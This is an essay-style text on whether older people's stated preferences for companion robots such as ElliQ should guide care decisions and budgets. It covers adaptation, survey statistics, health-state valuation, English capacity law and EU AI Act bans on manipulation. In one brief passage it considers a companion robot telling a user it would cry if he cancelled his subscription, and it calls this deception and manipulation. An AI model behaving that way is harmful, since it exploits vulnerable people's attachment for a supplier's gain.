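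The woman may not be expressing an adapted preference, because "I prefer the robot" leaves out what she prefers it to. If she is comparing it with an empty afternoon, or with a volunteer who stays for ten minutes and checks his phone, she may want unhurried human company as much as she ever did. The manager should find out which comparison she has in mind before anyone theorises about how she changed.

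A more serious objection is that talk of adaptation can be a respectable way of ignoring people. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon describes growing evidence that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Many non-disabled people find this so hard to believe that researchers have called it the "disability paradox". One could explain these ratings away by saying that disabled people have adapted to a tragedy. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reasoning, when misapplied, entrenches existing biases. Disabled people's satisfaction with their lives looks distorted only if one already assumes that those lives must be worse.

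Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences, one focused on autonomy and the other on well-being, both require looking at particular people and do not support a blanket dismissal.

Old people who like robots could easily face the same prejudice. A manager of 40 who finds the idea of a robot friend sad may decide that an old woman who says she likes her robot can't mean it. But she has had eight decades of human company and a year with the robot, so she knows more than he does about how the two compare.

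But the comparison with disability is limited, because disabled people who say their lives are good are usually contradicting what those around them believe, and have little to gain by pretending. The woman's preference suits nearly everyone else. It saves the home money and spares her daughter some guilt, so people have reasons to encourage it and few to question it. That doesn't make her preference less genuine, but the manager has reason to check that he isn't believing her too readily.

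### Earlier and later selves

Even if nothing is wrong with the woman's new preference, she once wanted something else, and her old wish might still deserve some weight.

Derek Parfit points out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. A child who wants to drive trains when he grows up doesn't want to drive them if he has lost interest by then. The woman's wish for visitors was probably mostly like this, because she wanted company she would enjoy. If she no longer enjoys it, satisfying the old wish would do nothing for her. But suppose she had also said, "Don't let me become someone who would rather talk to a machine than to my own daughter." That wish was about what sort of person to be, and she made it in case she changed.

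Parfit's best-known example is a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Parfit thinks that if he does beg her in middle age, she may see her promise as one she made to the young man, which the older man can't release her from.

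If the woman's daughter made such a promise, she has a reason to keep calling and visiting whatever her mother now says, but a weaker one than the Russian wife's. The nobleman expected to be corrupted by wealth, while the mother may have learned something about robots that she couldn't have known when she asked. Holding the mother to her old wish also burdens her as she is now, because she has to sit through the visits. If someone drops an ideal because she now thinks it mistaken, there seems to be little reason to hold her to it, but it is often hard to tell whether she rejected the ideal or just gave up on it.

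Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a way to give every self a say. He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who have to make a decision together, and takes a weighted average of how much each values an option:

value of an option = a × past rating + b × present rating + c × future rating

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. Suppose the manager must choose between visits and the robot for the coming year, and the woman's selves would rate them as follows. The numbers are invented, and each future rating is the one she would give after a year of that option.

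| | Visits | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Her past self | 9 | 2 |
| Her present self | 5 | 7 |
| Her future self | 8 | 8 |

If the past, present and future selves count equally, visits average 7.3 and the robot 5.7. If the past self counts for nothing and the other two count equally, the robot scores 7.5 and visits 6.5. Visits score higher when the past self has more than one-eighth of the total weight and the present and future selves split the rest evenly.

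The calculation shows where the disagreement lies but doesn't resolve it, since the manager and the daughter could accept all six ratings and still argue about that eighth. Pettigrew gives people a lot of freedom to choose their own weights. But his theory is meant for someone choosing for herself, and the manager has no obvious right to decide how much the woman's past should matter to her. The method also only works if her selves use the same scale, which is as doubtful here as it was when Carroll and colleagues added up a robot's rewards over time.

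Her future ratings are no basis for choosing between visits and the robot, because she would come to like whichever one she got. They also can't show whether the home was right to let her visits lapse a year ago. Keeping the robot may be best for her now, even though keeping the visitors would have been better then.

### False beliefs about the machine

Suppose the woman says that the robot is fond of her and misses her at night. Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) argues that people want others to care about them, and that a robot can only produce the illusion of care. Her enjoyment is real, but if she thinks the robot cares about her, she isn't getting what she wants. Her preference for the robot then carries less weight, for the same reason that a patient's preference for a medicine would if the patient misunderstood what it does.

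One reply is that many users aren't mistaken. People cry over novels without believing the characters are real, and Jan Worrell, who at first insisted that ElliQ was an "it", could be upset to see it slumped and dark without thinking it was in pain. If the woman likewise talks about the robot missing her without believing that it does, she has no error to correct.

She may also like the robot because it is a machine. A resident who tells it the same story every morning because it can't get bored understands it correctly. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 248 publications on robots in the care of older people. It includes the arguments that a robot with no interests of its own can intrude less on privacy than a carer does, and that relying on a robot can make a person less dependent on other people.

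The philosopher Nancy Jecker, whom Leineweber and colleagues quote, offers another reply. In a pandemic, when many older people would otherwise be alone, robots "afford companionship where it is lacking". That is a good reason to provide a robot when nobody can visit, but it doesn't help the manager, who now has visitors to offer.

The hardest cases involve people with dementia, who are more likely to take a robot for a person or an animal. Some of the literature suggests that they may benefit more, such as through lower stress, if carers accept a degree of deception. Leineweber and colleagues consider the ethics of this unsettled, and warn that much of the wider debate rests on hope and fear rather than evidence. Their search ended in March 2023, before companions built on large language models became common. These talk much more convincingly than older robots, which gives users more opportunity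 to be mistaken.

If the woman in the care home has a false belief, only the reasons that depend on it should count for less. If she likes the robot because she thinks it loves her and because it reminds her of the date, the second reason should still count in full. The manager should also look for false beliefs about people. The woman may think that her daughter stopped visiting because she was a burden, or that volunteers come only out of duty. A preference for the robot based on those beliefs is no better informed than one based on the belief that it loves her. Her daughter might be able to correct those beliefs with a phone call.

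### Residents and carers disagree in both directions

In practice, care staff will often decide whether a resident's preference is genuine. *Misalignments of values and preferences* (Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu, 2025), which analysed interviews with 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland, found that carers have values of their own. The interviews covered alarm buttons, wearable devices and sensors, not companion robots.

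Some carers wanted more monitoring than older people did. One worried about residents who fall and lie injured for hours because nobody hears them. But a woman in her nineties who lived alone had accepted that she might fall, and said, "And if I fall out… I just fall out." Another carer described pressure mats that sound an alarm when a resident gets out of bed. Residents who dislike the mats clamber out over the foot of the bed to avoid them.

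A man whose wife had called for help after he fell saw the value of a call button for when he was alone. Some carers, however, doubted that monitoring very old people was worthwhile, and one wondered whether such a resident still wanted to live. Carers also complained about residents who ring every five or ten minutes for a glass of water or a scratch on the back, though one recognised that a resident who rings for no apparent reason may be lonely and want someone to come.

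Several of these remarks could be signs of adaptation. One nursing-home resident said, "We have to be happy that we have someone to do it." Another, who was known for never ringing her bell, thought people should look after themselves first. She may have held that principle all her life, or the staff shortage may have made it easier to live by. The interviews don't show which is true, and staff who welcome fewer calls have little reason to ask.

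Tian and colleagues argue that care works best when the carer and the older person share an outlook, and recommend that the two discuss their views on risk, ageing and death. But they hold that staff still have a duty to provide access to some minimum level of care, even if both sides think it unnecessary, and should at least help the person explore what her preference means. By analogy, if the woman and her carers all agreed that she needed nobody but the robot, the home should still make sure that she could see people.

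This protects residents who have adapted too well, but someone has to set the minimum, and the study gives no figure. The researchers also showed people pictures of the technology instead of observing its use, and did not interview carers and residents in pairs. The study therefore shows a range of values rather than how often a particular resident and carer disagree.

### Three separate questions

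Much of the disagreement about adapted preferences comes from treating three questions as one: how a preference arose, whether the person endorses it on reflection, and whether she had real alternatives. The answers can differ, as they do for these three versions of the woman in the care home, all of whom say they prefer the robot.

| How her preference arose | Does she endorse it? | Could she have visitors instead? | What the home should do |
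|---|---|---|---|
| She knew that nobody was coming and decided to make the best of it | Yes | No | Let her keep the robot, and offer visits too |
| She talked herself out of wanting visitors without noticing, then had six weeks of visits | Yes | Yes | Believe her |
| She got into the habit of talking to the robot all day | No, she wishes she saw more people | Yes | Help her to use it less |

The origin of a preference is mainly a reason to look more closely. The second woman's preference began as the fox's did, but she has since had what she once couldn't get and still doesn't want it, so the origin no longer matters much. The first woman formed her preference with a clear head, but the home still can't use it as an excuse for not offering visits.

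Her endorsement matters most for what happens in her own room. Taking away a robot that she values and has thought about would need a very good reason, and her preference's suspicious history isn't a good enough one. Endorsement can't guide decisions about residents who can't reflect on their preferences, and Begon explicitly excludes severe cognitive impairment from her account.

Whether the alternatives were real is the easiest of the three to check, and the only one the manager can change. A visit is a real alternative if the same person comes reliably and has time to talk, and if the woman can accept without losing the robot or feeling that she is a nuisance. So he should include her in the scheme. If, after a couple of months, she knows the volunteer and still prefers talking to the robot, he can give her place to someone else and ask her again in the spring.

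## Allocating services by what people say they want

A care-home manager who isn't sure what a resident wants can ask her again later. A public agency with thousands of clients usually asks once, adds up the answers and commits a year's budget. If the agency's existing services have shaped those answers, it will tend to fund the same services again.

### Where wishes enter the budget

In England, the Care Act 2014 requires councils to start by assuming that each person is the best judge of her own well-being, and to find out what she wants to achieve in daily life. But she qualifies for support only if illness or impairment leaves her unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes, such as washing, eating properly or keeping up relationships, and this significantly affects her well-being. The council then sets a personal budget equal to the cost of meeting those needs, which she can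 often take as cash to arrange her own help.

A person's wishes mostly affect how money for services is spent, but they can also affect whether the person gets any. Suppose a woman sees nobody all week but no longer minds because she has a talking robot. If an assessor asks how being alone affects her, she may say that it doesn't, and the assessor may conclude that she has no significant need for company.

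England's annual survey of people who use social care has a similar weakness. Respondents say whether they have as much contact as they want with people they like, and the government publishes the results for each council. A council's figure rises if people see more of their friends, but also if they stop wanting more contact.

Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, pays for much home care in the United States. Federal rules generally require a written plan for each person, based on what she can do and what matters to her, and staff must review it at least once a year. Washington State now supports ElliQ through Medicaid, an arrangement that Intuition Robotics (2026) calls "landmark statewide reimbursement".

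*ElliQ earns Washington state Medicaid support for smart care* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports the news and gives results from the 2023 pilot that Jan Worrell joined. Participants used ElliQ 60 times a day on average, and 95 percent (19 people, if all 20 participants answered) said it reduced loneliness, but only 43 percent said that it made them feel safer, less lonely and less anxious. That statement combined three claims, which may explain the lower figure, and the gap shows how much the results depend on wording.

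Agencies also survey whole populations. New York City's Department for the Aging (NYC Aging) hopes that its report *The State of Older New Yorkers* (2025) will show where resources can do the most good. Nearly 9,000 older adults and caregivers took part in the survey. Of the older adults, 22 percent wanted more opportunities to socialise and 17 percent were very lonely. Few of them can have had a companion robot, so their answers are a useful record of what people wanted before such devices became common.

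Waiting lists influence budgets too. In *Testimony of Greg Olsen* (2025), Olsen told New York State legislators that the governor's budget included $45 million for documented unmet needs among older people. But a county with no visiting scheme will have no waiting list for visitors.

### Nine hundred robots in New York

New York State's Office for the Aging announced in May 2022 that it would give ElliQ robots to more than 800 residents. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors, but ElliQ isn't one-size-fits-all* (2023) put the cost at $1.4 million over two years. By July 2024, the pilot had become a recurring state budget item of about $700,000 a year, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024). In August 2026, CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely* reported that the agency had placed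 900 ElliQs and more than 40,000 robot pets, and that about 300 people were waiting for an ElliQ.

At those prices, each ElliQ costs the state about $780 a year. *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023) gives the median wage of American care workers as $15.43 an hour. The same $780 would pay for about 50 hours of a care worker's time, or a little under an hour a week, not counting the cost of travel, training and supervision.

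Olsen replied to the suggestion that he use people instead by saying, "I can't snap my fingers and make somebody show up at Mrs. Jones' house". His agency also offers friendly visitors and phone trees, and he maintains that the devices add to human help and don't replace it. The budget supports his claim, since ElliQ costs less than 2 percent of the $45 million for unmet needs. Marie Defrancesco, one of the users Fry interviewed, already had a robot dog and regular visits from a home health worker, but still felt lonely until ElliQ came.

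County staff decide who is a good match for the robot. They ask questions such as how often an applicant feels that no one really knows her well, consult any caregivers, and exclude people with dementia. The agency therefore already has some record of how lonely people were before they received it.

Martha Lipham, who lives in a senior living facility in Elmira, got her ElliQ after a volunteer who visits to chat recommended her. She told WAMC that she liked the building's bingo night but preferred ElliQ to the people she played with, and had recently skipped bingo to stay home with it. She was also less interested in going outside. Lipham may have found ElliQ better company than her neighbours. But she uses a wheelchair and found it hard to leave the complex, so part of what she wanted may have been an easier way to get out. Asking her whether ElliQ makes her less lonely would not reveal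 that.

### What the 95 percent refers to

CBS News reports that the agency's data show a 95 percent reduction in loneliness and isolation, which, taken literally, would mean loneliness had almost disappeared among users. But according to a slide accompanying Olsen (2024), *Testimony of Greg Olsen*, 95 percent of clients found ElliQ helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being. That is a much smaller claim, since clients who felt only slightly less lonely could agree with it. Olsen had already described this figure as a 95 percent reduction when he spoke to WAMC in September 2023.

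The slide shows the answers to two questions, each with four possible answers, and combines the top two. On one question, 59 percent of answers were in the top category and 37 percent in the next. On the other, the figures were 76 and 20 percent. All the percentages are consistent with a total of 274 answers. Fry was already reporting the 95 percent figure in September 2023, so the number on television three years later may come from the pilot.

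Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, trace New York's 95 percent to 107 older adults who had lived with ElliQ for at least 30 days. Their own survey covered 15 programmes, including New York's, and ElliQ itself asked users the questions. Some people may find it awkward to tell a robot that it hasn't helped. Dor Skuler, chief executive of Intuition Robotics, is one of the paper's authors. Broadbent told Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, that the company had mainly run the study.

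In that wider survey, 80 percent of respondents agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. But only 173 of the 278 people approached answered, and they had used their robots on more days than those who didn't. The figure for all 278 would be about 50 percent if everyone who didn't answer would have disagreed, and about 87 percent if they would all have agreed. Broadbent and colleagues recommend following up with the people who didn't respond.

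Both groups required 30 days of use, so neither could include people who gave up their ElliQ in the first month. WAMC reports that the company resets returned robots and sends them to someone else, but neither the testimony nor the paper gives the number of New Yorkers who returned theirs or their reasons. On another slide, Olsen states that clients use ElliQ consistently over time, although the averages shown there range from about 21 to 62 interactions a day.

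There was no comparison group either. Demaitre's article mentions "randomized controls", but Broadbent and colleagues describe none, and Broadbent called a randomised trial the next step. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) was recruiting older adults for a study of ElliQ.

New York's figure is therefore weak evidence that ElliQ relieves loneliness, though a companion robot could still do that. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the robot group than in the comparison group. ElliQ might have a similar effect, but then the agency should say that it expects a benefit, not that it has measured a 95 percent reduction.

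The evidence for the robot pets is better in one respect. In a pilot that began in 2018, the agency gave them to 60 people and tracked their loneliness on a standard scale. According to a New Yorker passage quoted by ArtsJournal, 70 percent were less lonely after a year, though some of them might have felt less lonely by then without a pet. This figure also changed in much the same way as ElliQ's. In 2024 slides, Olsen credited the pets with a "75% reduction in loneliness, isolation and pains".

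According to the same slides, 84 percent of members of the Virtual Senior Center, which runs live online classes and chats, felt less lonely. The 75, 84 and 95 percent figures measure different things, and each comes from people who had taken up the service it describes, so a legislator can't tell from them whether ElliQ deserves the most money. None of the slides shows which service people would choose if they could have any of the three.

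### A hundred clients

Suppose an agency has 100 clients. If asked today, 70 would prefer a weekly visit and 30 a companion device. The agency can afford only one service for everyone. Suppose also that a year with either service wins over 30 percent of the people who had preferred the other, and that nobody else changes her mind. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Prefer visits | Prefer a device |
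|---|---|---|
| Before either service | 70 | 30 |
| After a year of devices for everyone | 49 | 51 |
| After a year of visits for everyone | 79 | 21 |

If the agency gives everyone a device, 21 of the 70 people who wanted visits change their minds, and a majority prefer devices in a survey at the end of the year. If it sends everyone a visitor, 9 of the 30 who wanted devices change their minds, and an even larger majority prefer visits. The survey results support the agency's choice in either case.

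Devices win their majority narrowly here. If p is the share who wanted a device at the start and c is the share of the others who are won over, the share who want one after a year is

p + c(1 − p).

If p is 0.3, that exceeds one-half only if c is above about 29 percent. A less appealing device would still gain support, but the survey would show that most clients wanted visits.

A rise in the share of clients who prefer devices might not show that clients changed their minds if unhappy clients had dropped out. Suppose 51 of 100 clients prefer devices and 49 still want visits. If 20 of those 49 return their devices and the agency surveys only the remaining 80 people, the share preferring devices rises to 51 of 80, or 64 percent, though nobody else has changed her mind.

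Asking whether the device is helpful would produce an even better result, because someone can find a device helpful and still prefer a visitor. If all 51 people who prefer devices find them helpful, and so do 44 of the 49 who prefer visits, the agency can report that 95 percent of its clients find the device helpful. New York's figure could therefore be accurate even if almost half its users, or all of them, wanted something else.

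The 21 people who changed their minds may have been right to, but they had no visits that year, so they learned only about devices. The people who received visits likewise learned nothing new about devices. An agency that wanted an informed answer would let its clients try both for a few weeks before asking them to choose.

It could also assign the services by lottery. If half of the 100 clients received devices and half received visits, after a year about 51 percent of the device group and 21 percent of the visit group would prefer devices. The 30-point gap would show how much the services had changed people's answers.

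### Patients or the public

Health economists have argued for decades about a similar problem. To compare treatments, they often count *quality-adjusted life years*. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a worse state counts as less, such as 0.6. That number depends on who is asked, because people who live with an illness or disability tend to give higher numbers than people who only imagine it.

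This is one form of the disability paradox. For the 1999 article that named the paradox, Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. A little over half of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

The choice of raters affects who gets treated. For example, the public might rate a condition at 0.6 while the people who have it rate it at 0.9.

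| Gain for each year of life | Using the public's rating | Using patients' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Curing someone of the condition | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Saving the life of someone who will still have it | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Using patients' ratings instead of the public's raises the calculated value of saving patients' lives but lowers the value of curing them. Someone who wants disabled people to have both life-saving treatment and good rehabilitation therefore can't get the higher value for both by choosing one set of raters.

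In *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, Paul Menzel, Paul Dolan and colleagues (2002) argue that the case for using patients' ratings of their own health depends largely on how they have adapted. A man who can no longer walk may have become skilled with a wheelchair, taken up other activities and found new goals. His higher rating then reflects a real improvement in his life, which is a good reason to use it. But he may also have lowered his expectations or lost sight of what full health was like, and those changes are a poorer reason to give his treatment less priority. His rating is likely to combine all of these changes in a single number.

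Asking people who have been in both states doesn't settle the matter. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did, and about as low as people who had never had one. The former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients may have rated their lives too favorably.

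The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. Patients describe their own health on a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. NICE then values those descriptions using the preferences of members of the general public, who have been asked questions such as how many years of life they would give up to avoid a given state of health. The main argument for this is that the public pays for the service and anyone may come to need it. Sweden's pricing agency, TLV, has instead preferred ratings from people who are in that state of health.

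### What carries over to care technology

People who have never lived with a companion robot may misjudge what that is like, just as they may misjudge what it is like to be paralyzed. In the American survey by Schönmann and colleagues, people who needed care were less averse to being washed by a robot than people who didn't. An agency that let healthy 45-year-olds decide whether an 85-year-old should have a robot would be relying on people who know little about either her life or the device.

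When patients adapt to an illness, they report less distress, so a cure looks less worth paying for. When clients get used to a device, however, the case for paying for it gets stronger. If they have also got used to having no visitors, the case for paying for visits gets weaker, and both changes favour what the agency already buys.

A robot's maker profits when users become attached to it, but no company profits from persuading people that they like being ill or paralysed.

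Care agencies also have an advantage over health economists because they can let people try the options before rating them. An agency can easily give someone a robot for a month and then a visitor, whereas health economists can't give people a disability for a month to inform their ratings. Agencies can therefore rely much less on what the public or their clients imagine.

NICE's division of labour could be adapted to this. The public, through its representatives, would decide how much to spend and what nobody should have to go without. Clients who had tried the options would choose which kind of help they got for the money. Neither this arrangement nor a satisfaction survey would settle how an agency should treat clients whose preferred service costs twice as much.

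### Asking first, and asking about something else

The simplest remedy is to ask people what they want before they get the service. In the example, the agency would record 70 votes for visits and could not later mistake the 51 for a preference people had held all along. It would have to ask them to choose between visits and a robot, since almost anyone might accept a free robot if the alternative is nothing. The programme has probably not yet changed the people on New York's waiting list, but the list shows only that about 300 people would like a free ElliQ.

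People who are asked early may turn down a device they would later welcome, as Jan Worrell nearly did. Asking them after a trial of a few weeks would give a better-informed answer, but would lose some of the protection against attachment influencing it.

New York could learn a good deal from its waiting list. When devices become available, the agency could choose recipients by lottery from among suitable applicants. After six months, it could repeat its loneliness questions with those who received an ElliQ, those who gave it back and those still waiting, and ask each of them whether they would prefer the robot or a weekly visitor. Nobody would have to give up a device they already had, and most of the extra cost would be for interviewers' time.

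Another remedy, used in England's eligibility test, is to combine people's wishes with a measure of what they can do. This protects people who ask for little, since a man who says he manages well may still qualify if he can't wash or cook. It also limits how far a supplier can increase spending by making its product popular.

Help can change how well people function as well as what they prefer. If a dressing robot leaves a woman less able to dress herself, her next assessment will show a greater need, and the agency will have an apparently objective reason to keep paying for the robot. To avoid this, the assessor would need to compare her with similar people who have had less help, or see whether she improves with practice. Measures of function also capture little of what people enjoy. A robot that makes a woman laugh every morning may be worth $780 a year even if she walks no better.

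It makes sense to use measured function mainly to decide how much help a person gets, and their wishes to decide what kind. A woman who can't leave her flat would qualify for help with companionship whether or not she said she was lonely. She could then choose between a visitor, a lift to the day centre and a device.

### A floor under human contact

An agency can also commit to offering everyone some human contact, whatever the surveys find. In the example, the 49 people who still wanted visitors would get at least some visits even after devices had won the vote. The scoping review describes a study in London and Osaka in which older participants saw the appeal of a companion robot but worried that it might replace human contact.

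An hour a week with a paid care worker would cost slightly more in wages than an ElliQ does, so guaranteeing it to all 900 users would roughly double the cost of the programme. Volunteers would be cheaper, but someone would have to recruit and organise them. A guarantee would also not ease the shortage of workers that Olsen describes unless the agency paid enough to attract more.

An hour a week would mean a lot to someone who sees nobody and little to someone used to a full house. Councils short of money might also treat the minimum as all that anyone needs.

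Keeping alternatives funded costs more, but it lets people switch if they change their minds. Suppose the agency in the example closes its visiting scheme after 51 of its clients choose devices. The coordinator leaves and the volunteers find other things to do. A year later, 10 of the 51 tire of their devices but can no longer get visits instead. The next survey will compare the device with nothing, and the device will probably win by a wider margin.

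Personal budgets are supposed to prevent this by letting people take their money elsewhere, but they work only if other services are available. The Care Act requires English councils to promote a range of good-quality services in their area, but a direct payment for a visitor is still of little use in a village where nobody will come. The agency therefore has to pay for some places on a visiting scheme before anyone asks for them, and accept that a few will stay empty. Without these spare places, a client who says she prefers her device has no real alternative, though auditors may call them waste.

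### Who gains when users' answers count for less

All these remedies give users' current answers less influence over the budget, which is open to a serious objection. Disabled people fought for personal budgets because officials used to decide what was good for them. If an agency can now reply that their wishes are merely adapted, it has a new justification for making those decisions again.

Officials could also apply the argument selectively. In the example, 79 clients prefer visits after a year of visits. A manager who needs to cut costs could say that they have got used to visitors and would soon get used to a device. That would be true of some of them. It is equally true that some of the 51 who prefer devices have got used to devices and would soon get used to visitors, but the manager has less reason to mention this.

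Suppliers could also gain if agencies trust users less, because agencies would then rely more on scales and data, and the supplier often owns the data and helps to choose the scale. Broadbent and colleagues used a seven-question survey for companion robots because they considered the alternatives too complex for users. That concern is reasonable for people in their eighties, but a supplier that picks the outcomes, collects the answers and supplies the usage logs has more influence over the result than a user who says she doesn't like the product.

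The best protection is to separate decisions about a programme from decisions about its clients. An agency can doubt that a 95 percent approval figure justifies buying another 900 robots without doubting Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow in the New York programme, who told Fry that she loved hers. She should keep her robot; the agency's doubt is about what to offer people who don't have one yet, and whether to close something else to pay for it.

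Rules made in advance would also limit officials' discretion. An agency could commit to applying the same test to every service, whether cheap or expensive, and let older people help choose the outcomes it measures. It could also publish how many clients gave up each service and pay someone independent to ask them why. In New York, that would give a say to people left out of the 95 percent figure.

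## Relying on stated wishes in decisions about one person

After an agency decides what to offer, someone still has to decide whether a particular person should have it. For example, a retired bus driver of 84 has early Alzheimer's disease and lives alone. A carer comes every evening to cook his supper and sits with him while he eats. His daughter thinks a talking robot might keep him company for the rest of the day. Over the next two years, the family and the council may have to decide whether to introduce the robot, whether to keep it, whether it can replace the carer, and when to remove it.

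| Decision | What he might say | What follows if he was mistaken | What to add to his word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | "I'll give it a go" | He sends it back, fairly easily in the first weeks | A plain account of what it does and records |
| Continuing | "Leave it where it is" | He has paid for longer and may be more attached | A review now and then |
| Replacing the carer | "I don't need her now" | She has another client, and he may wait months for a new carer | A trial during which he can have her back |
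| Removing | "Take it away" | He misses it and may not get the same one again | Switch it off at once, but store it for a month |

Suppose a man with an assistive robot has a 10 percent chance of regretting any given choice. If he asks the robot for the radio instead of a chat and regrets it, he loses a few minutes. If he gives up his carer and regrets it, he could go months without proper suppers. Only the choice about the carer is worth checking, even though he is equally likely to regret either one.

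Some choices are harder to undo than they look. Jan Worrell cancelled her deposit on an assisted-living place within months of getting ElliQ, and such places fill up. A robot is easy to give back in the first week but much harder once losing it would distress the person. Daily routines can also become hard to reverse. A woman who lets a robot dress her can change her mind the next day, but after two hundred mornings she may no longer be able to do up the buttons herself. Somebody should ask her every few months, though not every morning, whether she still wants the routine.

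### Capacity and best interests

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, starts from the assumption that an adult can make his own decisions, including unwise ones. He lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment of his mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his choice. Before concluding that he lacks capacity, the people around him must give him whatever practical help they can, such as explaining the choice in the morning if that is when he thinks most clearly.

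The test applies to one decision at a time, so the bus driver might be able to decide about the robot but not about the carer. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice. To decide about the robot, he needs to understand roughly what it does, what it records and that he can return it. To decide about the carer, he also needs to understand that if she leaves, nobody will notice if he stops eating, and that she may not be free to come back. An assessor could reasonably include in the relevant information that people often grow attached to such robots.

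A wish shaped by a machine isn't in itself a sign of incapacity. If the man prefers the robot because it doesn't fuss, and understands what he would be giving up, the Act leaves the choice to him. But suppose he believes that the robot will die if he stops talking to it, and his dementia prevents him from taking in any correction. If he then refuses to go into hospital because he fears the robot will die, he may be unable to weigh the information about his treatment, in which case someone else would have to decide.

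Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone who makes a decision for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant the person wrote while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced them. The Act doesn't rank past wishes above present ones. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the aim is to see the matter from the patient's point of view, and acknowledged that the strain of illness might have changed his earlier views.

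A note he wrote before the robot arrived is valuable because the robot can't have influenced it, though it wouldn't bind anyone. The Act makes valid advance refusals of medical treatment binding, but keeping someone company isn't ordinarily treatment, so "never leave me alone with a machine" would count as a wish to take seriously.

### Will, preferences and conflicts of interest

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. States must give them the support they need to use it, and safeguards must ensure respect for their "rights, will and preferences" and prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention rejected best-interests decisions for disabled adults. It said that if real efforts fail to establish what someone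 wants, others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences. The committee's reading is not binding, and England and Wales still use a best-interests test.

Someone's will and preferences can conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler understands "will" as a person's deeper, lasting commitments and "preferences" as what the person wants at the moment, and would usually give priority to the will. If the bus driver has always believed that people should eat together, that might be his will, and eating alone with the robot only a preference. But two years with a robot could change a commitment as well as a preference. A daughter who misses her father as he was may also be too ready to treat his old habits as his will.

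The safeguard against conflicts of interest is easier to apply. The supplier earns money if he keeps the robot, and the council saves money if he gives up the carer. Neither should be the only one to ask him what he wants.

### Can a machine influence someone unduly?

The UN committee looks for signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between a person and whoever helps her make decisions. A robot that is merely good company shows none of these, but one that told the bus driver it would cry if he cancelled his subscription would be deceiving him, and probably manipulating him.

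English courts have considered undue influence in both medical and financial decisions. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman injured in a car accident refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that doctors could treat her despite the refusal, partly because of the mother's influence. The judges distinguished between persuading a patient and overbearing her will so that she no longer decides for herself.

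In cases about money, a court can presume undue influence even if nobody meant any harm. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood gave its superior most of her fortune. The superior hadn't pressed her or kept the money for herself, but the court presumed undue influence because the woman had vowed obedience and had no independent advice. Her claim still failed because she had waited years to bring it. Under *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the presumption requires a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for an explanation. A large gift to the robot's maker would call for one, but a subscription of $40 a month hardly would.

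A lawsuit could name the company that sells the robot as a defendant, but not the robot itself. The hard part would be persuading a court that trust in the robot amounts to trust in the company, since the user may never have thought about the company. A company that wrote or trained the robot's appeals to the user to renew would have difficulty denying the connection.

These doctrines fit a single decision made under pressure better than a slow change of taste. If the bus driver has gradually come to prefer the robot, he is doing what he now wants when he sends the carer away, and nothing is overbearing his will. The law of undue influence therefore covers the worst sales tactics but not most of the loop described in earlier sections.

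### The European bans

Two bans in the European Union's AI Act come closer. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must materially distort behaviour and meet the same harm test, but it need not impair the ability to make an informed decision.

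The bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left these bans in force. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

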